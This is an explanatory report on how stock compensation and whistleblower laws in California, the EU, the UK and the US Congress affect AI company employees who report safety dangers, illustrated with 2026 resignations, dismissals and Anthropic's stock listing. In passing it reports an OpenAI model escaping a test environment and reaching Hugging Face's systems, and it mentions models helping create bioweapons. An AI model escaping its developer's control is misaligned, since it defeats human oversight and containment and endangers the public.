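Most safety researchers probably qualify. A product engineer who discovers a danger by accident may not, and the definition doesn't mention contractors or former employees. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility. Employees who don't qualify can still use California's general whistleblower law, but it protects reports of illegal conduct, not of dangers that break no law.

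A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but only if it results from a catastrophic risk. The legislature defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain behaviour, such as a model helping to create a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists.

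Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argued in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that this threshold is too high. They gave the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. To be protected, an employee who had predicted that escape would have needed reason to think it could cause catastrophic harm.

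The criticism is fair, but SB 53 also protects reports that a company has broken the law's transparency rules, and those reports have no such threshold. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If OpenAI's framework had required stronger containment of the escaped model, a covered employee could have reported the violation without predicting any number of deaths. The protection therefore depends partly on what companies promise, since a vague framework gives employees less to report.

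Covered employees can take these reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. The list does not include journalists or the independent expert body that the right-to-warn letter proposed. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter.

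An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. They must first show that their report probably contributed to the company's action. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can award legal fees and issue a temporary order while the case continues. The court must consider whether the retaliation might discourage other covered employees from speaking up when it decides whether to issue that order.

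SB 53's only provision on equity is that a loss in its value does not count as damage to property. This provision applies to the $1 billion threshold, so a crash in a company's share price is not a catastrophe under the law. The provision does not settle whether an employee can recover stock lost through retaliation.

The attorney general must publish anonymised information about employees' reports every year from January 2027. This should be the first official evidence of how much safety staff use the law.

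### What an exit agreement can still restrict

SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to block the reports it protects. Under California's general rules on separation agreements, an employer also can't stop a departing employee from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, and must give the employee at least five business days to consult a lawyer. OpenAI's seven-day deadline in 2024 would usually have met that minimum.

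California also forbids employers from requiring workers to release legal claims before paying wages they are already owed. That rule would support Lawrence Lessig's argument about Daniel Kokotajlo's vested equity.

Because of these limits, companies can pay people to stay silent about conduct that is dangerous but lawful. A company could offer a departing researcher $1 million in new stock for a promise not to criticise its plans, as long as the researcher remained free to report illegal conduct and the dangers that SB 53 covers.

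### Protection in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires developers of powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered reports that a company has broken the Act. The European AI Office, which supervises these developers, has accepted anonymous reports through an online tool since November 2025.

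The directive covers more people than SB 53 does. It protects former workers, contractors and shareholders who learned of a breach through their work. It also covers both violations and conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. Whistleblowers may go public if authorities fail to act in time, or if they reasonably believe the public faces imminent danger. Once a whistleblower shows that they reported a breach and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it had other reasons for its action.

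The EU whistleblower directive's definition of retaliation includes financial loss, so it could plausibly apply to a company that shuts a former employee out of a tender offer for reporting a breach. National courts would have to decide whether it does, and whether "full compensation" includes unvested stock in an American parent company. It's also uncertain how far the directive helps someone who works in San Francisco and reports a breach to EU authorities.

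Google DeepMind's London staff fall under British law, which is more generous than EU law in one respect. It protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger and that reporting it is in the public interest, even if nobody has broken a law. Compensation for dismissing a whistleblower has no upper limit. As in the EU, workers get less protection if they go to the press than if they report to their employer or a regulator.

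### The federal bill

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private-sector employees, but it does protect those who report securities fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies even if they report only to a manager, so Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company listed. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also covers employees of private companies such as OpenAI, but only if they report to the SEC before the retaliation happens. An AI researcher could use either law only by connecting a safety problem to a breach such as misleading investors.

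Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to fill this gap, with two other Republican senators and three Democrats as cosponsors. LawAI says the controversy over OpenAI's exit papers helped persuade lawmakers that they needed new legislation.

The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect people who report that a company has broken the law or has not dealt with a serious threat from AI to national security, public health or public safety (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). It would also cover reports of security lapses, such as the weak protection against theft that Leopold Aschenbrenner described in his memo to OpenAI's board. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, notes that the bill would cover former employees and independent contractors,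 and that they would not have to prove anyone had broken the law.

Sayidali and colleagues favour the bill's test of a "substantial and specific" danger because courts have not read the phrase as requiring a catastrophe. The same test has protected federal government employees for decades. They add that most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, though New York's is an exception.

AIWI also supports the bill but wants a stronger version. It approves of the bill's protection for reports to managers, regulators and Congress, and its ban on agreements that force future disputes into private arbitration, which can keep them out of open court.

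Under the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an employee would complain first to the Labor Department and could sue in federal court if the department did not act. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights, according to congress.wiki.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* shows no action since the Senate referred it to a committee on the day it was introduced, and only one of the committee's 23 members had cosponsored it. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical terms in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress was still working on. If neither passes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to introduce a new bill.

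Congress is also considering broader AI legislation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals for regulating frontier AI. None would override stronger state laws, so SB 53's protections would probably survive if one of them passed.

### An employee dismissed after reporting a danger

The safety researcher from the earlier example earns $440,000 a year and, after 12 months, has $9 million in unvested stock, which vests at $250,000 a month. The researcher tells a manager in California that a model could help terrorists make a biological weapon, and a week later the company fires the researcher.

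SB 53 covers this case best. The researcher's job probably makes them a covered employee, the danger is one the law lists, and the manager is a permitted recipient. The timing would help show that the report contributed to the dismissal. If the company cited poor performance, it would need strong evidence that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway.

An early court order returning the researcher to work could be especially valuable because their stock could continue to vest during the case. This would matter most to someone close to a vesting cliff.

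Without such an order, recovering the stock is possible but uncertain. SB 53 leaves other legal remedies available, and a California employee can also seek damages for a dismissal that violates public policy. American courts have sometimes included lost stock in damages for wrongful dismissal. The researcher would have to show how long they would probably have stayed and what the stock would have been worth. A court would normally subtract what they earned, or reasonably could have earned, elsewhere. If they quickly found a job with $1 million a year in stock, the recoverable loss would be closer to $6 million than $9 million.

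The federal bill might change the amount considerably. If the researcher wins reinstatement after two years and has earned nothing in the meantime, the amount depends on whether a court counts stock as part of back pay.

| What counts as back pay | Two years' loss | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Salary only | $880,000 | $1.76 million |
| Salary and vesting stock | $6.88 million | $13.76 million |

If only salary counts as back pay, even doubling it replaces about a quarter of what the researcher lost over those two years. Any compensation for the missed stock would have to come from other damages. The remaining $3 million could vest normally after the researcher returned if the company restored the original grant.

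The reason for a dismissal is often in dispute. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had objected to a product launch, accusing her of sex discrimination, which she denies. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in 2024, before SB 53 existed. If the law had applied, his security memo to the board might have qualified as a protected report, and OpenAI would then have had to prove that the memo made no difference. But the law would not have protected him for sharing a document with three outside researchers, which OpenAI treated as a leak. If the company could show clearly that it would have dismissed him for that alone, he would probably have lost.

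### An employee who resigns in protest

Now suppose the company ignores the warning but does not punish the researcher, who then resigns. The researcher cannot recover the $9 million under whistleblower law, because it compensates people for retaliation and the company has not retaliated. An exception applies if an employer deliberately makes conditions so intolerable that a reasonable person would feel forced to leave, but strong disagreement with the company's safety decisions would rarely meet that standard.

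In *Schachter v. Citigroup, Inc.* (2009), the California Supreme Court rejected the argument that unvested stock is pay employees have already earned. David Schachter, a stockbroker at Smith Barney, later part of Citigroup, chose to take 5% of his pay in restricted stock that vested after two years. According to *Compensation Used to Purchase Forfeited Restricted Stock Not Deemed Earned Unpaid Wages*, he resigned in March 1996, before the stock vested, and lost all of it without getting back the pay he had used to buy it.

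Schachter brought a class action in 1998, arguing that California employers must pay all earned wages when someone leaves. The court agreed that restricted stock was a form of wages, but held that he had not earned it because he had not stayed for the agreed period. Citigroup owed him neither the cash nor a share of the stock for the months he had worked.

A researcher at an AI company would have a weaker claim than Schachter, because he had given up part of his ordinary pay, while AI companies usually grant stock on top of salary. Under the decision, someone who resigns four months into a six-month cliff, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic, is also unlikely to win four months' worth of stock.

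Dixon and Sueda (2009) point out in *The Contractual Basis of Incentive Compensation Re-Emphasized* that, under Schachter's plan, people dismissed without cause before vesting got back the money they had put in. A company could write a similar exception for safety staff who resign over a documented danger, but no law requires one.

*Schachter* is more helpful to people with vested stock, because once an employee has met every condition, the stock is an earned wage and California's rules on paying wages apply. The court upheld a condition of continued work, which is quite different from the promise of silence that OpenAI demanded.

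The law therefore favours a researcher who reports a danger and stays over one who resigns at once. The researcher who stays may recover some unvested stock if the company retaliates, while the one who resigns is certain to lose theirs, even if both had the same concern and evidence.

### An employee who criticises lawful conduct in public

A third researcher thinks the company is building more capable models too quickly. They publish an essay that says so and reveals no confidential information, and the company fires them. The company has followed its safety framework and broken no law.

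SB 53 would not protect a researcher who speaks publicly, because it does not cover disclosures to the public. The federal bill would probably not help either, since it is designed for reports to managers, regulators and Congress. The EU directive sometimes protects public disclosure, but only if the researcher discloses a breach. California's rules against controlling employees' political activity might protect someone who campaigned for a new AI law, but they are an uncertain basis for a claim by someone who criticised their employer's products.

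The researcher would therefore probably lose all $9 million in unvested stock. They could improve their position by first reporting the concern to a manager or the attorney general, but only if they reasonably believed it met one of SB 53's two tests. A general objection to the pace of AI development would probably meet neither.

If the researcher resigned before publishing, the company might still exclude them from share sales. No whistleblower law clearly requires a private company to let a critic of its lawful conduct into a tender offer.

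### Rewards for reporting

The SEC protects whistleblowers and also pays them between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when their original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. People can report anonymously through a lawyer. An AI company might face such a penalty if it told investors it had completed safety tests it never ran, and the employee who reported it could receive a reward.

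No comparable reward exists for reporting an AI danger as such. SB 53 and the EU directive don't provide one, and the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* confirms that the federal bill doesn't either. It explains that Congress normally creates rewards only when it sets broad standards for an industry. Rewards like the SEC's are paid out of penalties, so they require a rule that someone has broken and a regulator that can impose a fine.

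Rewards could make up for lost equity, but only if the penalties were large. For an award to replace the researcher's $9 million, the SEC would have to collect at least $30 million if it paid the highest rate, 30%, or $90 million if it paid the lowest, 10%. SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation. If California paid 30% of that, the researcher would receive $300,000, a little more than one month's vesting.

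## Resignations, dismissals and open dissent in 2026

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after four months there. He lost his stock because none of it would vest until he had worked for six months, and no law would have repaid him for it. He did research on pretraining, the stage at which an AI model learns from a vast body of text, and was not one of the company's safety staff. Huamani (2026) reported that he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic.

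Coxon announced his resignation on X, where he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that can improve itself. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he argued their safety work was inadequate under the pressure they faced, not that it was fake. He thought researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also objected to private companies making such a decision alone. *OpenAI’s ‘Alien Mind’ Essay, & Asimov’s Three Laws* (Parekh, 2026) quotes his estimate that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

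In an interview the next day, Coxon said he no longer had anything to gain "by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", because he had left before any of his equity vested. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

### What Coxon gave up

The size of Coxon's Anthropic grant isn't public. If it was $4 million, vesting over four years, and the share price stayed level, he lost about $333,000 of stock for the four months he had worked, because he left before the cliff. If he had stayed until early November, $500,000 would have vested. The other $3.5 million would have been pay for another three and a half years of work.

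His loss was larger if the share price had risen since he joined. The Business Index's *Why an Anthropic Researcher's Exit Could Rattle AI's $2 Trillion Bet* (2026) reports that Anthropic was considering a stock market listing at a $2 trillion valuation the week he left. His first stock would have vested about two weeks before the shares began trading.

Coxon also said he was leaving the AI industry. That probably cost him more than losing his Anthropic stock did, because a rival would have offered him a new grant.

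Coxon's OpenAI equity is harder to assess. If he spent about two years and eight months at the company, two-thirds of a four-year grant would have vested before he left. OpenAI's valuation rose about tenfold between early 2024 and August 2026. Unless he sold most of his stock, the equity he kept may well be worth more than the equity he gave up.

### Whether the sacrifice makes his warning more credible

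Coxon wrote in his post that the fear inside AI companies was "not a marketing stunt". He was answering the suspicion that these companies exaggerate the dangers of their products to make them seem powerful, which would mean that employees with stock profit from spreading alarm. Losing his Anthropic stock removed one reason to doubt him. People usually worry about the opposite effect, that stock keeps employees quiet.

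Coxon's OpenAI equity means that part of the suspicion remains. He gains if frightening predictions raise the value of all the leading AI companies, but he was speaking against his own interest if they lower it. It isn't obvious which effect they have, because an investor who reads that a technology could escape human control may decide it is either too risky to own or too important to miss. In November, Coxon discussed the holding with Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford.

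Coxon held OpenAI shares, but his remarks don't fit an attempt to damage a competitor. He criticised OpenAI by name in the same sentence as Anthropic, and he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals. OpenAI was also still private, so he was criticising a company that could affect when he sold his shares.

Giving up unvested stock is stronger evidence of a critic's sincerity the less likely an insincere critic would be to do it. If sincere critics are ten times as likely as insincere ones to give it up, a reader who thought there was a 50% chance that a critic was sincere should raise that to about 91%, and a reader who started at 90% should raise it to about 99%. The sacrifice therefore persuades doubters most and adds little for readers who already believed that AI researchers mean what they say.

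Coxon's sincerity does not show that he is right. He warned about the effects of competition: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Outsiders can judge that argument regardless of what he owns. His finances would matter more if he had reported something only an insider could have seen, such as a falsified safety test, because readers would then have to rely on his word.

Treating lost stock as a test of credibility also has a perverse effect, because a public that trusted only people who had given up everything would mostly hear from newcomers. Employees earn stock during the same months in which they learn about the company. The people who know most nearly always own a good deal of equity, and someone who leaves before the vesting cliff, without any stock, has had little time to learn. This problem applies less to Coxon because of his years at OpenAI.

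Coxon's financial sacrifice does not explain why his warning spread so widely either. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, noted that others had said much the same before and asked why this time was different. Coxon's post already had more than 115 million views when Mills broke the news that he had lost his equity. Most of those readers were probably reacting to a researcher who had quit and said that AI could kill everyone, without knowing about the lost equity.

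The case shows that a large payment two months away can fail to keep someone at a company, but not how often such payments succeed. An employee with the same fears who waited until November, collected the stock and left quietly would look like anyone else changing jobs.

### Resignations after years of vesting

David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, which describe the risks of its models. He resigned after three and a half years and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

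Nothing is publicly known about Robinson's equity. Someone who joined OpenAI with a four-year grant and left after three and a half years would normally own seven-eighths of it and forfeit the rest, along with the unvested part of any later grants. Robinson probably lost a smaller share of his joining grant than Coxon did, but he may well have had more to lose by criticising his former employer, because he was there long enough to build up a large vested holding.

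Robinson was responsible for OpenAI's safety reports, so he would have seen both what the tests found and what the company chose to publish. Although Coxon gave up more stock, Robinson is probably the more credible witness on OpenAI's safety practices.

Most researchers who resign over safety resemble Robinson in this respect. Mills noted that others, particularly from Google, had left after years of work and "presumably after their stock vested". Il Sole 24 Ore reported that Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, left in February 2026 to write and study poetry, and published a resignation letter arguing that the world was in danger. His equity isn't public either.

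These departures don't simply show people overcoming golden handcuffs, because OpenAI has repeatedly closed or merged its safety staff's teams. The Next Web lists the superalignment team in May 2024, the AGI Readiness team that October and the Mission Alignment team, which lasted only 16 months, in February 2026. It counts Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety, among the senior people who have left or been reorganised out of their jobs. An employee whose team has gone may give up a lot of unvested stock because the work they came to do no longer exists.

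### The October dismissals

On 1 October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, the escape from a test environment that summer. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside group OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

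OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported that the Wall Street Journal's sources alleged the three had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

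The three replied on 8 October with a four-page open letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two of its advisory bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR, and denied telling The Information about problems with monitoring Astra, OpenAI's latest model. They also urged the company to keep outside auditors and preserve its ability to monitor its most advanced models.

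*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes the separate accounts they each posted on X. Korbak said OpenAI had told him in person, but never in writing, that it was firing him because of the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. A security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting work, and that the IT department failed to remove it when she asked them to after she no longer needed it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". According to the joint letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details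 from material before sharing it.

OpenAI responded the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", AP reported. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several clear violations of its rules on handling information. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident and published no details of what the three had done.

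Outsiders can't tell who is right. The researchers' accounts are more specific, and Wang disclosed an accusation that many people would have kept private. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't easily publish, since employers who describe former staff's misconduct risk a lawsuit. Wang's account concerns reading an executive's email, which doesn't match the early report about sharing secrets with an outside organisation. OpenAI might have had a different complaint against each researcher, or the early report might have been wrong about one of them.

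The dispute resembles Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024. In both cases, a safety researcher sent material to outsiders after removing what seemed sensitive, and OpenAI treated the researcher as a leaker. Nolan (2026) argued in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. An auditor such as METR can reduce that control only if employees feel safe answering its questions.

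Nothing is publicly known about the equity of Korbak, Wang or Balesni. OpenAI had dropped its vesting cliff months earlier, so they should have kept whatever had vested by the day it dismissed them. It isn't known whether OpenAI offered them severance if they promised to stay silent, as it had offered Aschenbrenner equity on the same condition. If it did, their open letter suggests they refused.

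Their losses are weaker evidence of sincerity than Coxon's, because he chose to give up his stock and they lost theirs through OpenAI's decision. People who have just lost their jobs can also have a grievance. But these former employees may have accepted some risk beforehand by working closely with outside groups.

The dismissals probably matter most for the people who still work at OpenAI. The three wrote that OpenAI's handling of the firings was making former colleagues afraid to speak, and Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". Employees who are dismissed also stand to lose their unvested stock. An employee who receives the company's 2025 average of $1.5 million in stock every year would eventually have about $3 million unvested. If that employee used to see a 1% chance of being dismissed for talking frankly to an auditor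 and now sees a 5% chance, the expected loss of stock rises from $30,000 to $150,000.

A good offer from a rival would replace some of that, but the employee must make the estimate without knowing what the three did. If OpenAI had published a clear account of the offence, other staff could have avoided it and carried on as before. Because the company left the reasons vague, cautious people had reason to avoid anything similar, including conduct the company says it welcomes.

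### Employees who hold stock and speak anyway

OpenAI's staff still speak up. On 2 October, the day after news of the dismissals, Lovely (2026) published *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, an account based on internal Slack messages. Almost everyone at OpenAI receives stock, so its employees evidently do oppose their managers even when they have unvested equity to lose. They are safer when they do it together, because a company can dismiss three people far more easily than several hundred.

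The largest public example is *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Two years earlier, only four current OpenAI employees had signed the "Right to Warn" letter, all anonymously.

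Most of the 1,100 must own stock or be earning it, so the letter is good evidence that equity does not stop people from saying that AI development may need to slow down. It is much weaker evidence that they feel free to criticise their employers, because an employee has little reason to fear dismissal for signing the same letter as the boss. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, according to Il Sole 24 Ore, and Parekh names Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among the researchers behind the appeal. People who signed before their managers did took more of a risk, but the order of the signatures isn't public.

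The request was also unlikely to hurt any one company's share price. If a single company slows down, its rivals overtake it and its stock loses value. An international agreement would slow them all, and might protect the leaders from new competitors. The signatories were asking for help to develop the tools, not for anyone to stop, so they could sign and still expect to grow rich.

The letter also doesn't show what most staff think. Even if every signatory had worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, they would have made up only about 12% of the two companies' combined staff. The real share must be lower because employees of other companies signed too. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, never seen the letter or worried about their jobs.

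Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, went further than the letter when he replied to Coxon's post the day after it appeared. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that they were not clearly on track to have one. He considered current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026).

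Hubinger's equity isn't public, but as the leader of a research team at Anthropic he almost certainly has a substantial amount. His estimate of extinction risk probably did little to threaten it, because Amodei and other executives had warned about catastrophe for years while investors kept raising the company's valuation. His remark about having no plan was more awkward because he was responsible for the work, and he was talking about the company's best-known selling point while it was preparing to go public.

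Anthropic had no daily share price in September, so nobody can measure how investors reacted. Its listing went ahead ten weeks later. Concern about the share price is unlikely to have deterred Hubinger. If his post had reduced the value of a $2 trillion company by 0.1%, its shareholders would have lost $2 billion, but an employee with $10 million in stock would have lost only $10,000. The company therefore has a far stronger financial reason to discourage such a post than the employee has to avoid writing it.

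For that reason the employer's attitude matters more than the market's. No report suggests that Anthropic punished Hubinger for his post, which defended the company's intentions. His case shows that a senior employee with stock can say alarming things about Anthropic when the company tolerates it, but not what would happen to a junior employee who accused a named executive of hiding a test result.

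Andrew Ho's criticism threatened the value of his own stock more directly. Ho worked at OpenAI for eight months and left after concluding that the leading AI companies were enormously overvalued. He still had about $700,000 in OpenAI equity and told Roytburg (2026), in *'I'm just stuck'*, that he was stuck with it. An extinction warning might raise or lower a company's valuation, but anyone who believed Ho would pay less for his shares. He spoke even though OpenAI controlled his chances of selling them. OpenAI may have found his complaint easier to ignore because it was about money, not safety.

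| Who spoke | Position at the time | What is public about their equity |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Resigned from Anthropic after four months | No Anthropic stock vested; some OpenAI equity, amount unknown |
| David Robinson | Resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years | Nothing |
| Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni | Dismissed by OpenAI | Nothing |
| Evan Hubinger | Employed by Anthropic | Nothing |
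| Andrew Ho | Had left OpenAI after eight months | About $700,000 in OpenAI equity |

The two people whose equity is partly known both told reporters about it, and in both cases it supported what they were saying. Coxon could show that he no longer profited from Anthropic's success, and Ho that he was criticising his own investment. Someone whose stock gave them a reason to play down a danger would be much less likely to mention the stock. Journalists' reports are therefore a poor sample for judging how people's equity relates to what they say publicly.

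### Yoshua Bengio's call to leave

On 8 October, the day the dismissed researchers published their letter, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), urging safety-minded staff to quit. Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, the method behind modern AI, had endorsed the right to warn letter two years earlier. That letter's signatories wanted to make it safer for employees to stay and speak. Coxon had made a milder appeal in September, when he called on other employees to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

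Answering the call would cost some people far more than others. A researcher who joined last month at a high share price would give up little beyond future pay. The researcher in the earlier example, whose stock had tripled, would lose $9 million in unvested equity by leaving after a year. If people respond partly to money, recent recruits will be more likely to answer Bengio's appeal than experienced staff whose grants have grown.

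It would also tend to leave the company's safety work to people who worry less about AI or have more to lose, because those who worry most and care least about their stock would probably go first. The people who stayed might be slower to object to a dangerous product. Bengio's side can reply that safety staff make a company look respectable and help it sell its models, so their departure would at least make the danger harder for outsiders to overlook.

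A researcher who plans to give the money away has a stronger financial argument for staying. Before tax, the $9 million in the example would pay 45 researchers a non-profit salary of $200,000 for a year, which could do more for safety than one person's resignation.

But the case for waiting to vest is weakest for employees who expect disaster soon, because the stock arrives month by month. If Coxon was right that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, a researcher who stayed on from October 2026 would receive 15 months of vesting by then, or $3.75 million, well under half the total. To receive it, the researcher would also have to avoid dismissal, and so would have a charitable reason as well as a selfish one to keep quiet.

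In November, Coxon expressed doubts about having left. Someone can doubt that resigning was the best response and still believe the danger is real, because employees can argue with managers every week, but once they leave they have to rely on public attention, which soon moves elsewhere. Coxon could still return to the industry, but he would start on a new grant and vesting schedule and would not recover the stock for his four months at Anthropic.

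## Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, ten weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned. Public trading removes most of the company's control over who may sell and gives the stock a public price. It also makes insider-trading law a routine concern, because employees may not sell while they know something important about the company that investors don't. Safety researchers who test unreleased models will be in that position more often than most of their colleagues.

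The company sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, and existing holders sold another 23,648,646, according to Anthropic. Those holders received about $1.96 billion before fees. Ordinary staff do not seem to have been among them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026) reports that the seven co-founders realised nearly $2 billion from the listing, which is almost the whole sum. The number of shares the existing holders sold is also divisible by seven, which is consistent with each co-founder selling about $280 million worth.

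### When staff can sell

Many companies bar insiders from selling shares for about six months after a listing. Anthropic considered a longer lock-up than usual, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*, but it released staff shares in stages, starting on the first day.

MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that directors, officers, consultants and current and former employees, but not the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares that day. At the closing price of $97.17, those shares were worth $30.6 billion, more than four times the value of OpenAI's August buyback. Nobody outside the company knows how many of those shares staff sold. Fore reports that employees can sell another 35% of their stock after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026. They can sell the rest in stages after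 later earnings reports, over about a year.

About 1.3 billion more shares leave the lock-up on four dates between 15 December and 2 February. These seem to belong mostly to investors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) describes them as "other restricted shares", separate from the staff group, and some belong to a class that Anthropic's business partners hold.

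The first-day limit was 10% of the group's locked securities, subject to other conditions. This may have been more generous than it sounds, because the group's total probably includes unvested stock. If 315 million shares were 10%, the total was about 3.15 billion, which is more than all the shares under staff options and RSUs. If the same limit applied to each person, an employee with 500,000 shares' worth of equity, of which 200,000 had vested, could sell 50,000 shares on the first day, a quarter of their vested shares.

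Former employees got the same first-day terms as current ones, unlike in OpenAI's December 2024 sale. A researcher who resigns during the lock-up therefore shouldn't have to wait longer to sell vested stock.

### The plan for preset sales

Even after a lock-up ends, listed companies typically let most employees sell only during the weeks after an earnings report. In July 2026, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Anthropic was considering a stricter rule that would require all employees to sell through SEC Rule 10b5-1 plans, which fix the timing, amount and price of sales in advance. There seems to be no report that Anthropic adopted the rule. The first-day sales aren't evidence either way, because the company had to decide their terms separately.

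The rule would have been very unusual. Only 13% of S&P 100 companies require or encourage even their directors and executives to trade solely through such plans, according to a law firm cited in 董's *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例*, a Chinese account of the same report. Anthropic considered the rule because preset schedules would spread out sales that might otherwise push the price down, and would protect staff from accusations of insider trading.

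A plan protects an employee only if they adopt it in good faith and while they have no important inside information. Ordinary employees must then wait at least 30 days before the first sale. After that, the sales can go ahead whatever the employee learns.

A plan to sell shares on a set schedule could help safety staff in particular. Suppose a researcher discovers in March that an unreleased model has a dangerous fault, serious enough to delay its launch. Without a plan, the researcher can't lawfully sell until the news is public or no longer matters, and may miss the selling period after the annual results. With a plan adopted in January, the shares sell on schedule, and the researcher's manager doesn't have to decide whether to allow the sale.

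Employees lose the flexibility to trade as they wish, according to Liz Walsh, a lawyer at Mayer Brown. A researcher who decided to resign in protest and needed two years' living expenses at once might have to wait until the next scheduled date to sell shares.

Part of the reason for the proposal was that Anthropic wanted to keep sharing information openly with its staff after the listing. Dario Amodei gives employees long talks about the company's direction twice a month and writes bluntly on its internal Slack channels. Telling employees less would also reduce the risk of insider trading, but it could damage internal dissent more than any selling rule, since employees can't object to a plan they haven't heard about.

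### Who holds the $232 billion

Most news reports put staff wealth at $232 billion, or about $44 million for each of 5,300 employees. That figure covers only options and RSUs, so it excludes the founders' main holdings. Fore puts these at about $19.9 billion each, or $139 billion for all seven, and Cameron also counts the founders' fortunes separately. It isn't clear whether the founders also hold some options or RSUs. The lock-up terms suggest that they needn't, because the 3.15 billion securities in the non-founder group are enough to account for the entire pool.

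The figure also leaves out shares that employees already own outright, such as those they bought by exercising options, so it understates their holdings. But it divides the whole pool of options among current staff, and former employees probably hold some of those options, which would make the average too high. The sizes of these errors aren't public.

The RSUs in EconoTimes' calculation, all still unvested when trading began, make up 37% of the pool.

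The distribution is also very uneven. If 2,800 employees have more than $10 million each, as in the model that Cameron cites, the other 2,500 can hold at most $25 billion in total, or 11% of the pool. The 2,800 would then average at least $74 million. A safety researcher hired in 2026 is much more likely to be in the poorer group and has probably not vested much, so the $44 million average is almost useless for estimating what that person holds.

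### A price that moves every day

Consider an employee with 500,000 vested shares who sold none on the first day.

| Price | Value of 500,000 shares |
|---|---|
| Offering price, 18 November: $83 | $41.5 million |
| Opening price, 19 November: $111.50 | $55.75 million |
| Close, 19 November: $97.17 | $48.59 million |
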